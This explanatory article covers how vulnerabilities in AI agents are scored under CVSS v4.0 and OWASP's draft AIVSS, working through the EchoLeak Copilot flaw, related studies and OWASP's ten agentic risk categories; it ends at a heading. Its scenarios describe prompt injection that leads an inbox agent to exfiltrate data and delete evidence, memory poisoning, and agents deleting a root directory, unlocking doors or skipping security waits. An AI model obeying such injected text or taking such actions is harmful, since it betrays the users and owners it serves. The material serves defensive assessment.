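# Vulnerability Scoring for AI and Agentic Systems, and the Role of Public Review

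## What a vulnerability score is and why AI agents strain it

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone can exploit to cause harm. Vulnerability scoring gives each weakness a number or a class, so that people who can't fix everything at once can decide what to fix first. The standard method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and was designed for conventional software. More recently, several groups have drafted scores for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps by operating other software. The main draft is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes open guidance on software security. OWASP releases its drafts for public review, when anyone may comment before the text becomes final.

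### From a flaw to a score

Most vulnerabilities start as ordinary programming mistakes, such as forgetting to check the length of an input or leaving an administrator's page open to any visitor. Months or years later, someone notices. If they report the flaw, it will usually get an identifier in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in a widely used Java logging library, is CVE-2021-44228. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign these identifiers. Many of these organisations are software makers that number the flaws in their own products.

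An identifier doesn't indicate how severe the flaw is. To rate severity, someone answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack needs a password, and what the attacker gains. The answers are then turned into a CVSS score. The software maker often does this, but analysts at the National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards agency NIST runs, have also scored many entries, so one flaw can have two different official scores.

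Islam (2024), in the Black Hat conference talk *The CVSS Deception*, gives the usual sequence as discovery, a request for a CVE identifier, scoring and prioritisation, and then a patch. Scores fall into severity bands, including High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 and above). Scores are useful because no security team can carefully read every vulnerability report. By Islam's count, disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 7,928 in 2014 to 34,007 in 2024. In August 2026, NIST asked the public how it should modernise its vulnerability database. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, argued that AI-driven threats are outpacing the old ways of managing vulnerabilities and proposed four structural changes.

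People use vulnerability scores mainly to decide which flaws to patch first. Ken Huang, who leads the AIVSS project and proposes to extend CVSS, calls it application security's "universal language" for this purpose in *CVSS Was Built for Code, Not AI Agents*. Organisations also use scores to set deadlines. In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix Critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 15 days and High ones within 30. A software maker may issue an emergency fix and a public warning for a Critical flaw but leave a Medium one for the next routine release. Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, commonly pay more for flaws in higher severity bands, though other factors also affect the reward. Microsoft's Zero Day Quest, described in Adversa AI's *Towards Secure AI Week 48*, offered up to $4 million in total and applied a multiplier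 to rewards for flaws in scenarios the company had chosen.

### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad a flaw is if someone exploits it, regardless of how likely that is. Risk combines severity with the likelihood of exploitation and what is at stake for a particular owner.

Suppose a PDF reader has a flaw that lets a malicious file take over the computer. A hospital reception desk uses the reader to open attachments from strangers all day, on a machine connected to patient records. A museum uses the same reader on a kiosk that shows six fixed documents and has no network connection. The flaw is equally severe in both places, but the hospital should patch it this afternoon, while the museum can wait for routine maintenance.

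People nevertheless use severity scores as if they measured risk. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for grading the risk of AI systems in operation, cites a complaint by Kim and colleagues that CVSS serves as a proxy for organisational risk. Some recent figures suggest how much severity and risk can differ. In *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded once an AI agent checks* (2026), Markovic reports that an AI agent examined 9,967 cloud security findings graded High and changed the grade of 75% of them. About half of its verdicts relied on evidence from outside the flagged resource. The results show how much a grade can change when the assessor considers a flaw's surroundings, but the new grades are an AI system's opinion, not a count of flaws that turned out to be harmless.

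### Agents, tools, memory and prompt injection

An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. By itself, a large language model can only take in text and produce text, so the worst result is a bad answer on a screen.

Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web search, a database query, a command line or an email account. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. This loop repeats until the task is done or something stops it. Many agents also have memory, a store of notes that persists between sessions. OWASP's AIVSS version 0.8 defines agentic systems as those that can set and pursue goals, plan, and act through external tools with the help of memory and context.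 It also acknowledges that industry, standards bodies and academics have no agreed definition, so two assessors may disagree about whether a product is an agent before they score it.

Prompt injection is text that an AI system reads as data but follows as an instruction. A language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks where the instructions end. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an agent manages an inbox. An attacker who knows the email address, but has no password or malware, sends a message containing hidden instructions. The agent reads it, searches the inbox and other internal sources for sensitive information, sends what it finds to the attacker, and deletes the original message so that no one notices it.

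Memory lets an attack of this kind unfold slowly. In another OWASP scenario, an attacker spends weeks feeding a marketing agent small preferences about which websites to trust, and the agent stores them. When someone later asks it for a blog post drawn from the most engaging sources, it publishes links to sites the attacker controls.

### One database flaw in two systems

OWASP explains the need for a new score by comparing the same SQL injection flaw in two systems. SQL injection is an old, well-understood flaw in which a program inserts a user's text directly into a database command, so a user who types a fragment of command language can make the database run it. OWASP supposes an instance with a CVSS score of 8.0, in the High band. One system is a passive reporting tool that fetches and displays figures. The other is an autonomous agent that can read the database, interpret the results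 and email them to a competitor. The faulty code and its repair are the same in both, but OWASP argues that the agent raises the severity from High to Critical because its abilities multiply the damage the flaw can do.

The comparison is hypothetical, and it doesn't by itself show that the agent makes things worse. An attacker who can extract the whole database through the reporting tool can also email it to a competitor without an agent. The agent adds to the harm only under further conditions. For example, the attacker might be unable to reach the reporting tool because it sits on an internal network, but able to reach the agent by email. Or the database might hold passwords that the agent can use elsewhere. OWASP means this second case when it says that agents can chain vulnerabilities together. Both cases are plausible, and both depend on how the owner has set up the agent.

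A CVE entry describes a flaw and has the same published score for everyone who runs the software. An agent's reach is partly a matter of severity, because it affects the flaw's consequences, and partly a matter of risk, because it depends on one owner's circumstances. AIVSS adds to the CVSS score to account for the agent's abilities, which mixes severity with risk. AIVSS version 0.8 calls the result "final risk" in one place and "overall severity" in another.

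### Why agents are harder to score

AI agents are hard to score mainly because their behaviour varies from one run to the next, the harm they can cause depends on what they are permitted to do, and many of their failures involve no faulty line of code.

A conventional flaw tends to work every time or under conditions that a tester can write down. Testers treat exceptions, such as bugs that appear only when two operations collide at the wrong instant, as special cases. With a language model, variation is normal, and the same hidden instruction may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. OWASP concludes that assessors must think about probability where they used to think about exploitability. Suppose an injected instruction works once in twenty attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work, and might then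 report that the agent is safe. An attacker who sends fifty emails has a 92% chance of at least one success. A fair score therefore depends on how many tries the attacker gets.

An AI system may also change after it has been scored. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an early draft, notes that AI systems evolve silently through retraining or prompt variations. A supplier can also replace the model behind an agent overnight, so that earlier test results no longer describe the system in use.

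Two agents may run on the same model and fall for the same trick, but one that can move money can do more harm than one that can only read a public help page. Researchers usually report the share of attacks that succeed, which shows whether an agent was compromised but not how badly. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) graded agents by the worst action they took, and found a defence with an attack success rate of zero that still let through an action outside the proper scope of the task.

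OWASP's priorities have moved in the same direction. In September, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its ten leading risks for applications built on language models. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third. A scorer who wants to account for this has to find out what the agent can access, which is often hard. Agents act through service accounts, access tokens and permissions borrowed from their users, and VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* describes OWASP's concern that organisations may not know which agent holds which credential.

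An AI agent can fail without any faulty code, which is perhaps the strangest kind of failure for anyone used to ordinary software. OWASP imagines a customer support agent with access to public documentation and a private engineering database. A stranger asks it to summarise all known issues with a software release. The agent interprets "issues" in the broad technical sense, uses its legitimate credentials to search the engineering database, and gives the stranger a list of unpatched security flaws. Every component worked as its makers intended, so there is no missing check for a programmer to add and no corrected version to install.

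The CVE system has trouble with such a case because an entry normally names a product and the versions affected. Software makers have obtained CVE identifiers for prompt injection in particular products, where they could change the software around the model. But a company that has assembled its own agent from a rented model and a dozen tools may have no product version to list. It can narrow the agent's permissions or require a person to approve certain actions, which limits the harm but leaves the weakness in place. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) reports similar advice from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, whose May 2026 guidance recommends starting agents on low-risk tasks with as few privileges as possible, and assuming that they will behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods mature.

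### OWASP, FIRST and the drafts so far

CVSS belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association that publishes the CVSS specification, an official calculator and training. OWASP, which has no authority over CVSS, is best known for its Top Ten list of web application risks. According to SANS's *SEC595*, OWASP compiles the list from data that companies contribute and reserves two places for the results of a survey of practitioners. AIVSS is an OWASP project that takes the CVSS score as its input, so a change that FIRST makes to CVSS can alter AIVSS scores.

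The drafts have followed quickly on one another:

- In December 2024 Adversa AI's weekly digest reported a first AIVSS proposal on the code-sharing site GitHub. Huang's repository, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, described the work as "proposal-stage" and dealt with AI systems in general, not agents in particular.
- On 27 April 2025 OWASP created its own repository for the project, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.
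- On 30 July 2025, the date that TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025) gives, OWASP released version 0.5, now centred on agents. Huang, in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, counted more than 100 contributors, listed founding members from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and NIST among others, and asked for feedback.
- In November 2025 OWASP presented the system at its Global AppSec conference. It was still a draft, and *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) expected version 1.0 the following year.
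- On 19 March 2026 the project released version 0.8, which Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, called a critical update.

Version 0.8 was still the newest draft on the project's site in early December 2026. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an August analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, scored its threats with version 0.5, five months after version 0.8 came out. The two versions calculate the score differently, so an AIVSS number means little unless the version is given.

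## How CVSS v4.0 scores a flaw, and what it misses in AI systems

CVSS version 4.0, the current edition of the standard severity score, came out in November 2023. Its specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), sorts the questions about a flaw, called metrics, into four groups. Base metrics cover properties that stay the same over time and across owners. Threat metrics cover what attackers are doing with the flaw, and Environmental metrics cover one owner's circumstances. Supplemental metrics add information without changing the score.

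EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a useful flaw to score because it involves an AI system and two official scorers disagreed about it. It was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions by drawing on a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and the attack worked even if the employee never opened it. When the employee later asked Copilot a routine question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and pass internal data to the attacker. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) lists chat histories, documents and SharePoint files among the data at risk. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the flaw was made public, and Field Effect reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

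### The Base metrics

There are eleven Base metrics. Five describe what the attack takes and six describe the damage.

Attack Vector is how close the attacker has to be. The values are Network, Adjacent (for example, on the same local network or within Bluetooth range), Local (with access to the machine, or through a user who opens a malicious file) and Physical. Remote attacks score higher because more people can attempt them. EchoLeak is a Network flaw, since the email can come from anywhere.

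Attack Complexity is High if the attacker has to get past a defence built to stop attacks, or first obtain a secret specific to the target. Otherwise it is Low. How long an attack takes and how many attempts it needs don't count. Both official scorers rated EchoLeak Low. An assessor could argue for High because the attacker had to word the email to get past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. But FIRST tells assessors to assume the attacker already knows the default defences, and to choose Low when the attack succeeds repeatably.

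Attack Requirements, new in version 4.0, covers conditions that an attack needs but that nobody set up as a defence. FIRST's examples are winning a race between two operations and getting into the network path between two machines. The value is None or Present. This is the closest the Base metrics come to the randomness of language models, because FIRST says that an attack with unmet requirements may "succeed only occasionally or not succeed at all", but the fit is poor. A model that follows one injected instruction in twenty may do so under ordinary conditions, and Present doesn't distinguish an attack that works half the time from one that works once in ten thousand tries. For EchoLeak, None is the more natural value. The attack depends on Copilot retrieving the attacker's email, which an assessor might count as a requirement, but the attacker can improve the odds by covering many topics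 in one message.

Privileges Required is the access the attacker holds before the attack, rated None, Low or High. For EchoLeak it is None. An agent usually has privileges of its own, but this metric doesn't count them. If an agent with administrator rights obeys a stranger's email, the rating is still None, the most severe value. The impact metrics have to account for what the agent can do with its rights.

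The User Interaction metric can be None, Passive or Active. Passive means that the victim does something ordinary, such as visiting a web page that an attacker has altered. Active means that the victim takes a deliberate step, such as importing a file or dismissing a warning. The previous version, 3.1, offered only None and Required, and both official scorers chose None for EchoLeak. In version 4.0, there is a good case for Passive, because nothing happens until somebody asks Copilot a question. An assessor could also argue for None, because people use Copilot by asking it questions, so the attacker only has to wait. Assessors face the same choice with almost any assistant that reads outside material.

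The six impact metrics rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, first for the vulnerable system and then for any subsequent systems, meaning other systems that the attack harms. Each is rated None, Low or High. Confidentiality impact is High if the attacker gets all the information in a system, or gets only some restricted information whose disclosure does direct and serious harm. EchoLeak's confidentiality impact is clearly High, and its availability impact is None. Its integrity impact is debatable, since the attacker changes what Copilot does but doesn't alter any stored data.

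To fill in these metrics, the assessor has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. FIRST defines a system as computing logic with a coherent function and a set of security policies, and counts a database that serves only a smart speaker as part of the speaker. People also use their mailboxes and SharePoint without Copilot, so by the same logic the documents belong to subsequent systems. But Microsoft runs the suite as one service, and Copilot works within each user's existing permissions, so an assessor could also treat everything as one system. The assessor records every answer in a vector string of abbreviations, such as AV:N for an Attack Vector of Network. In the impact metrics, V before C, I or A stands for the vulnerable system, and S stands for subsequent systems. If the documents belong to subsequent systems, the impact part of EchoLeak's string is VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:H/SI:N/SA:N.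 If everything is one system, SC:H becomes SC:N.

### Threat, Environmental and Supplemental metrics

The Threat group has a single metric, Exploit Maturity, whose values are Attacked, Proof-of-Concept (exploit code is public, but nobody has reported an attack) and Unreported. If the assessor leaves it blank, the calculation uses Attacked. A published Base score is therefore a worst case, and news that nobody is exploiting a flaw can only lower it.

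Owners set the Environmental metrics for their own systems. Three metrics rate how much the owner needs confidentiality, integrity and availability from the affected system. Any left blank also count as High, so these three can lower a score but never raise it. The others are Modified versions of the Base metrics, which let the owner replace any Base value with one that fits the local installation, and they can raise or lower the score. A company that runs a flawed product on an isolated network might change Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent, while one that gives every user administrator rights might change Privileges Required from High to None.

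The Modified metrics also include a value, Safety, that suppliers can't use in a Base score. An owner can assign it to the integrity or availability impact on subsequent systems if exploitation could predictably cause a major injury or worse to at least one person. The score for a flaw in an agent that controls medical equipment therefore reflects this danger only if the agent's owner fills in the Environmental metrics.

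The six Supplemental metrics are Safety, Automatable (whether attackers can reliably automate an attack across many targets), Recovery, Value Density, Vulnerability Response Effort and Provider Urgency. Value Density fits AI assistants fairly well. FIRST contrasts a single email client, where the attacker gains few resources, with a central email server, where the attacker gains many. An assistant that can search a whole company's mail resembles the server, but its Value Density rating does not affect the CVSS score.

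A score depends heavily on which metric groups the assessor used, so FIRST asks people to label their scores accordingly. CVSS-B uses only Base metrics, CVSS-BT adds Threat metrics, CVSS-BE adds Environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE uses all three groups. Software makers and the National Vulnerability Database typically publish only CVSS-B. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states in a section heading that CVSS-B measures severity, not risk.

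### From a vector to a number

Leaving aside the Supplemental metrics, there are about 15 million possible vectors. FIRST couldn't ask experts to rank them all, so it sorted them into 270 groups of roughly equal severity, called MacroVectors. A six-digit code identifies each group, and each digit is a level on one of six dimensions, with 0 the most severe:

| Digit | What it combines | Levels |
|---|---|---|
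| 1 | Attack Vector, Privileges Required, User Interaction | 3 |
| 2 | Attack Complexity, Attack Requirements | 2 |
| 3 | Impacts on the vulnerable system | 3 |
| 4 | Impacts on subsequent systems | 3 |
| 5 | Exploit Maturity | 3 |
| 6 | Whether a High impact falls on something the owner rates High | 2 |

The third and sixth digits depend on each other, and only five of their six combinations can occur. The total is therefore 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270.

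Experts compared sample vectors from the groups, called MacroVectors, and FIRST used their answers to rank the groups from least to most severe. Experts also chose the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical so that the bands would stay compatible with version 3. FIRST then gave the groups in each band scores within that band's range, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for Critical. The result is a lookup table with one score for each MacroVector.

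The most severe vector in a group gets the score in the table, and less severe vectors score slightly lower through interpolation. For each dimension, the calculator finds the gap between this group's score and that of the next group down. It multiplies the gap by the vector's distance below the top of its own group on that dimension, as a fraction of the group's depth. It then averages the results, ignoring any dimension with no lower group, and subtracts the average from the group's score. Suppose a group scores 8.0 and has lower neighbours on four dimensions. A vector is at the top of the group on three of them and halfway down on the fourth, where the next group scores 7.2. The reductions are 0, 0, 0 and 0.4, which average 0.1, so the vector scores 7.9. FIRST intended these adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking.

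The lookup table largely determines the score, and interpolation refines it. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination team at Carnegie Mellon University, omits interpolation from its implementation, which maps the MacroVector directly to a severity band and gives no numeric score.

A flaw that a supplier scores with Base metrics alone can fall into only 36 of the table's 270 groups. When the Threat and Environmental metrics are blank, the fifth digit is fixed at its worst level, the fourth cannot reach its Safety level, and only three combinations of the third and sixth are possible.

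INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak's version 4.0 severity as "Pending analysis". Running the vector through the official calculator gives the following results, with integrity set to None:

| Reading of EchoLeak | MacroVector | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| No user interaction; the documents are part of Copilot | 001200 | 8.7 (High) |
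| No user interaction; the documents are in subsequent systems | 001100 | 9.2 (Critical) |
| Passive interaction; the documents are part of Copilot | 101200 | 7.1 (High) |

The largest difference, 1.6 points, comes from User Interaction, and depends on whether asking an assistant a question counts as taking part in the attack. Changing where the system's boundary is drawn shifts the score by only half a point, but that moves the flaw into another severity band.

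### The older formula and EchoLeak's two official scores

Version 3.1 has no lookup table. Each answer has a numerical weight, and the weights go into a formula. When a flaw affects only the vulnerable component's own security domain, a case that version 3.1 calls Scope Unchanged, the calculation is:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction
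- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- Base score = Exploitability + Impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

If there is no impact, the score is zero. Experts' views shaped this formula as well. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared the formula's results with the judgement of the people who maintain CVSS and found a mean difference of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40. This comparison shows how well the formula represents its maintainers' opinions, but it doesn't test whether those opinions are right.

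Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records that the National Vulnerability Database scored EchoLeak with Scope Unchanged, High confidentiality impact and no other impact. The exploitability subscore is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, and the impact subscore is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Their sum rounds up to 7.5, which is in the High band.

Microsoft gave the same flaw 9.3, which is Critical. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's vector, which has the same four exploitability answers but adds a Low integrity impact and sets Scope to Changed, meaning that the harm crosses into another security domain. Scope Changed uses a different impact equation and multiplies the total by 1.08. That change alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the integrity impact accounts for the rest. The scores differ because the scorers disagreed about where Copilot's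 security boundary lies and what counts as tampering with an assistant.

CISA, using a different scheme, also changed its rating of the technical impact, from "partial" on 11 June 2025 to "total" in its 14 June assessment in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

Version 4.0 removed Scope because the separate ratings for impact on subsequent systems give the same information in more detail. If the two scorers made the same judgments under version 4.0, with Microsoft rating the confidentiality impact on subsequent systems High, their scores would be 8.7 and 9.2. The gap would shrink from 1.8 points to 0.5, but one scorer would still rate the flaw High and the other Critical.

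STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a second information leak in Copilot, published four months after EchoLeak. Microsoft gave it the same vector as EchoLeak, with a score of 9.3. Two flaws in one product may well deserve the same score. But if most flaws in AI assistants let a remote attacker with no account obtain confidential data, CVSS will do little to help defenders prioritize them.

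### Tests on attacks against language models

This concern motivated an early study by Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They collected 56 published attacks on language models, eight in each of seven types: white-box jailbreaks (where the attacker can see the model's internals), black-box jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, inference about training data, and poisoning. They scored every attack with four schemes: CVSS version 3; DREAD, an older method that averages five ratings from 0 to 10; the OWASP Risk Rating, which multiplies likelihood by impact; and SSVC, which uses decision trees.

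Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) served as raters. The researchers averaged the models' answers and reviewed their reasoning. They then measured how much each factor varied across the attacks, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) for numerical factors and entropy for factors with named values.

Most factors varied little across the attacks. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks. DREAD's Damage rating had a coefficient of variation below 10% in five of the seven attack types. In SSVC, 53 attacks had a known proof of concept. Attack Complexity distinguished attacks better than the other CVSS metrics did, and the OWASP ratings varied somewhat more because their scale runs to 10. The researchers concluded that existing schemes can't adequately distinguish between attacks on language models. They proposed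 measuring harms such as misinformation and loss of trust, and including the attack's success rate.

Nearly all the attacks reach a model over a network, so Network is the correct value for Attack Vector, and the uniform answers don't show that anything is wrong. CVSS also has to rank flaws in printers and operating systems, where the metric does vary. The uniformity only matters to someone ranking language-model attacks alone. Even then, the overall score can vary when most of its factors don't. The study's CVSS scores for the eight poisoning attacks range from 5.3 to 9.3, across three severity bands.

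The scoring had problems too. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical ratings, the researchers asked for "objective and distinct" evaluations, and the model changed some of its numbers. This matters because the study's main result is a measure of variation. Some scores also don't follow from their vectors. Four white-box jailbreaks have the same CVSS vector, but three score 7.5 and the fourth 7.1, when a fixed formula would give all four the same score.

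To check the models, the researchers had them score nine older CVEs with official scores. Seven of the nine CVSS vectors matched exactly, but the models may have seen those scores in training. Averaging three models' scores also helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) cites work on more than 31,000 CVEs in which Jafarikhah and colleagues found correlated errors across six families of language models and attributed them to vague descriptions.

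*LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored threats to systems built on language models with both CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating. The two methods gave four of the first five attacks in its table the same rating, but CVSS rated the fifth Medium and OWASP rated it Low. Unlike CVSS, OWASP considers the attacker's skill, which the paper suggests may matter less now that attackers can get help from language models.

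Two June 2026 benchmarks of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability, used CVSS v4.0. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a language model chose the metric values and the standard function calculated the score. Skills in the data exposure category averaged 1.84 and those in the supply chain category 2.30, both in the Low band, but the benchmark's own scale marked them as suspicious. *SkillVetBench* argues that CVSS has no metric for how easily a prompt can take over a skill, how skills become more dangerous in combination, or how instructions can leak data. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) makes much the same criticism and says that CVSS covers only an artefact's static characteristics.

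Missing metrics don't fully explain those low averages. CVSS has a metric for leaked data, and if a remote attacker can use a skill to extract sensitive files without an account, the confidentiality impact is High and the score is far above 1.84. An average that low means that the model acting as rater recorded little or no impact for many of the skills. That may have been correct if a skill contained a risky pattern but no flaw that anyone could exploit yet. In that case, the benchmark compared a measure of severity with a measure of suspicion, so a difference was to be expected. The criticism about combinations is stronger. One skill that reads private files and another that posts to the web may each be harmless alone, but scoring them separately misses what happens when an agent has both.

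### Scoring a path through a healthcare system

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, accept that CVSS does little to distinguish attacks on a model when it scores them individually, so they score whole attack routes through a system. They modelled a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. They considered three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and blocking access to them.

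Each goal has an attack-defence tree, a diagram with the goal at the top, the steps leading to it underneath, and defences attached to the steps. Each step has a CVSS v3.1 exploitability score, usually borrowed from a real CVE that involves a similar technique. If several steps are alternatives, the highest score counts, because the attacker takes the easiest one. If the attacker needs all of them, the score of the hardest step counts, which is the lowest. Impact is counted only once, at the goal.

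In the prompt injection path, the attacker first gains control of what reaches the model. The tree offers five ways to do this:

| Way in | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Infecting a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Hijacking a user's account | 2.84 |
| Being a malicious user | 2.84 |
| Intercepting web traffic | 2.22 |
| Stealing a session or access key | 2.07 |

The easiest scores 3.89, and so does the injection, so the path scores 3.89. Adding 3.60 for a High integrity impact gives 7.5. The National Vulnerability Database's score for EchoLeak has the same two components, although EchoLeak leaks documents and this flaw corrupts medical advice.

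Many other paths also scored about 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to having picked attacks that were easy to carry out over a network and given each goal one High impact. They also fixed Scope at Unchanged, so their scores could not vary on the metric that EchoLeak's scorers had disagreed about most. They regard the change in a score after adding defences as more useful than the score itself.

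They represent a defence by changing the CVSS answers. Strong multi-factor authentication, for example, raises the privileges needed to hijack an account from Low to High, which cuts that step's exploitability from 2.84 to 1.23. Securing only one of the five ways in achieves little, because the attacker can use another. Securing all five lowers the path's exploitability to 1.62, while safeguarding only the injection lowers it to 2.22. With the same impact, the Base score would fall from 7.5 to 5.3 or 5.9 respectively, both in the Medium band. Combining the two defences leaves exploitability at 1.62, because the hardest step determines the path's score.

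An engineer can use the trees to find where one defence would block several attacks, which individual scores don't show. But the gains follow from assumptions about what each defence does, and nobody tested them by attacking a working assistant. Each chain is also scored by its hardest step, so an attack with five difficult steps scores the same as an attack with one. The tree also omits the way in that EchoLeak used, where a stranger only had to send an email. Securing all five ways in that the tree does include, which is the best result in the study, would not have stopped that attack.

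Version 3.1 also lacked metrics for some problems the researchers wanted to score, such as prompts that run up huge computing bills and agents that call each other in endless loops. They consider version 4.0 better suited to such systems and suggest rebuilding the trees with it.

### Whether version 4.0 is enough

Much of the evidence against CVSS comes from version 3.1, and none of these studies used the Environmental metrics. Version 4.0 can therefore be defended on the grounds that it can already record most of what makes agents dangerous. An agent's tools act on subsequent systems, so the harm they do can be scored under the three subsequent-system impact metrics. An agent's permissions differ from one owner to the next, and the Modified metrics can account for those differences. The Safety value covers physical danger. If assessors publish only Base scores, the problem is how they use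 CVSS, and adding a new AI score on top won't fix it.

EchoLeak supports a good part of this argument, because its score can change with the deployment. A company whose Copilot can reach only published product manuals can set the modified confidentiality impact to Low, with no impact on other systems, which lowers the score from 8.7 to 6.9 (Medium). A law firm whose Copilot can search every client's files would keep confidentiality at High and also rate the impact on its document store High, for a score of 9.2. If a hospital found a similar flaw in an agent that could change medication orders, it could use the Safety value to raise the impact on subsequent systems to the most severe level. The three scores differ, and each owner can read the reasons in the vector. OWASP's reporting tool and autonomous agent, which share a database flaw, would also get different scores in version 4.0 if the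 agent could harm systems that the tool couldn't reach.

But owners have to do this work themselves, and they may lack a full record of what their agents can reach. With a hosted service such as Copilot, they also depend on the supplier to explain how the assistant retrieves and combines documents. Copilot customers had nothing to patch for EchoLeak, so a carefully adjusted score would have helped them judge how exposed they had been, but not decide what to fix next.

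Other gaps would remain even if every owner filled in every metric. CVSS can't express how often an attack works, since neither Attack Complexity nor Attack Requirements records a rate. The Base metrics also rest on the assumption that a flaw's basic properties stay constant. *CORTEX* cites several researchers who doubt this for AI systems, where vulnerabilities can shift as the system's behaviour drifts. An assessor can score the system again after each change if the supplier announces it.

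CVSS is also coarse at the top of the scale, where flaws in dangerous agents score. A single High impact on a subsequent system puts a flaw in the second most severe level for subsequent-system impact, below only Safety. Suppose a flaw in one agent lets it leak a confidential file store, and a flaw in another lets it leak the same files, rewrite the accounts and shut down the payroll system. All else being equal, both flaws fall into the same MacroVector, and their scores differ only by the small adjustment from interpolation.

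## How the categories of agentic vulnerability are defined and ranked

CVSS applies the same metrics to every kind of flaw. Under AIVSS, the assessor also puts each finding in a category. Security teams can use the categories to decide where to look for a fix and to count how often each kind of problem occurs. Version 0.8 has ten categories, which OWASP calls core security risks.

### The ten core risks

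The names below are slightly shortened, and the order and most of the examples are OWASP's.

1. Tool misuse is harm that comes from the way an agent chooses or uses its tools. A user asks an agent to clear a cache, and the agent deletes the computer's root directory.
2. Access control violation means that an agent acts beyond the permissions its owner intended. A developer builds a report-writing agent that runs with the developer's own access rights, and an ordinary employee uses it to read confidential accounts.
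3. Cascading failures spread from one compromised agent to the systems connected to it. A customer service agent passes corrupted data to loan and fraud-detection agents, which retry their failed checks until they overload the core systems and fraudulent transactions get through.
4. Orchestration exploitation is an attack on the way agents coordinate, through their messages, shared memory or trust in each other. Attackers take over a customer service agent and use it to send fraudulent requests, which the finance agents carry out because the sender is a trusted agent.
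5. Identity impersonation means that an agent passes for a person or for another agent. An agent with a cloned face and voice joins a video call as the chief executive and tells the finance director to wire money.
6. Memory manipulation corrupts what an agent stores or retrieves as context. An attacker gets a cryptocurrency agent to remember a false safety rule, which tells it to move assets to a certain address when markets are volatile.
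7. Critical-systems interaction covers agents that can affect infrastructure, live business systems or physical devices. An attacker fakes a rising temperature in a server room, and the agent in charge of the building cuts power to the servers and unlocks the door.
8. Supply chain risk comes from the models, data, libraries and outside services that make up an agent. A coding agent invents the name of a software package, an attacker registers that name with malicious code behind it, and the agent installs the package.
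9. Untraceability means that nobody can reconstruct who or what caused an agent's action. Attackers use a departed contractor's old access token to insert a backdoor, and the logs show only generic bot names.
10. Goal manipulation changes what an agent is trying to do. A caller claims to be locked out just before an urgent payment, and the agent skips a 24-hour security wait in order to help.

Several of these categories are familiar from ordinary software, although OWASP describes them as uniquely affecting agentic systems. In one of OWASP's critical-systems scenarios, a junior engineer gives an agent full administrative access to a company's cloud account. An attacker finds a flaw in the agent's monitoring dashboard that lets outsiders run commands, steals the agent's credentials and takes over the account. A conventional script with the same dashboard and access would fail in the same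 way, because the attacker never has to influence the model. If an assessor treats this as an agentic flaw, AIVSS may raise the flaw's score because the agent has a memory or acts without supervision, although neither contributed to the attack.

### One incident in three categories

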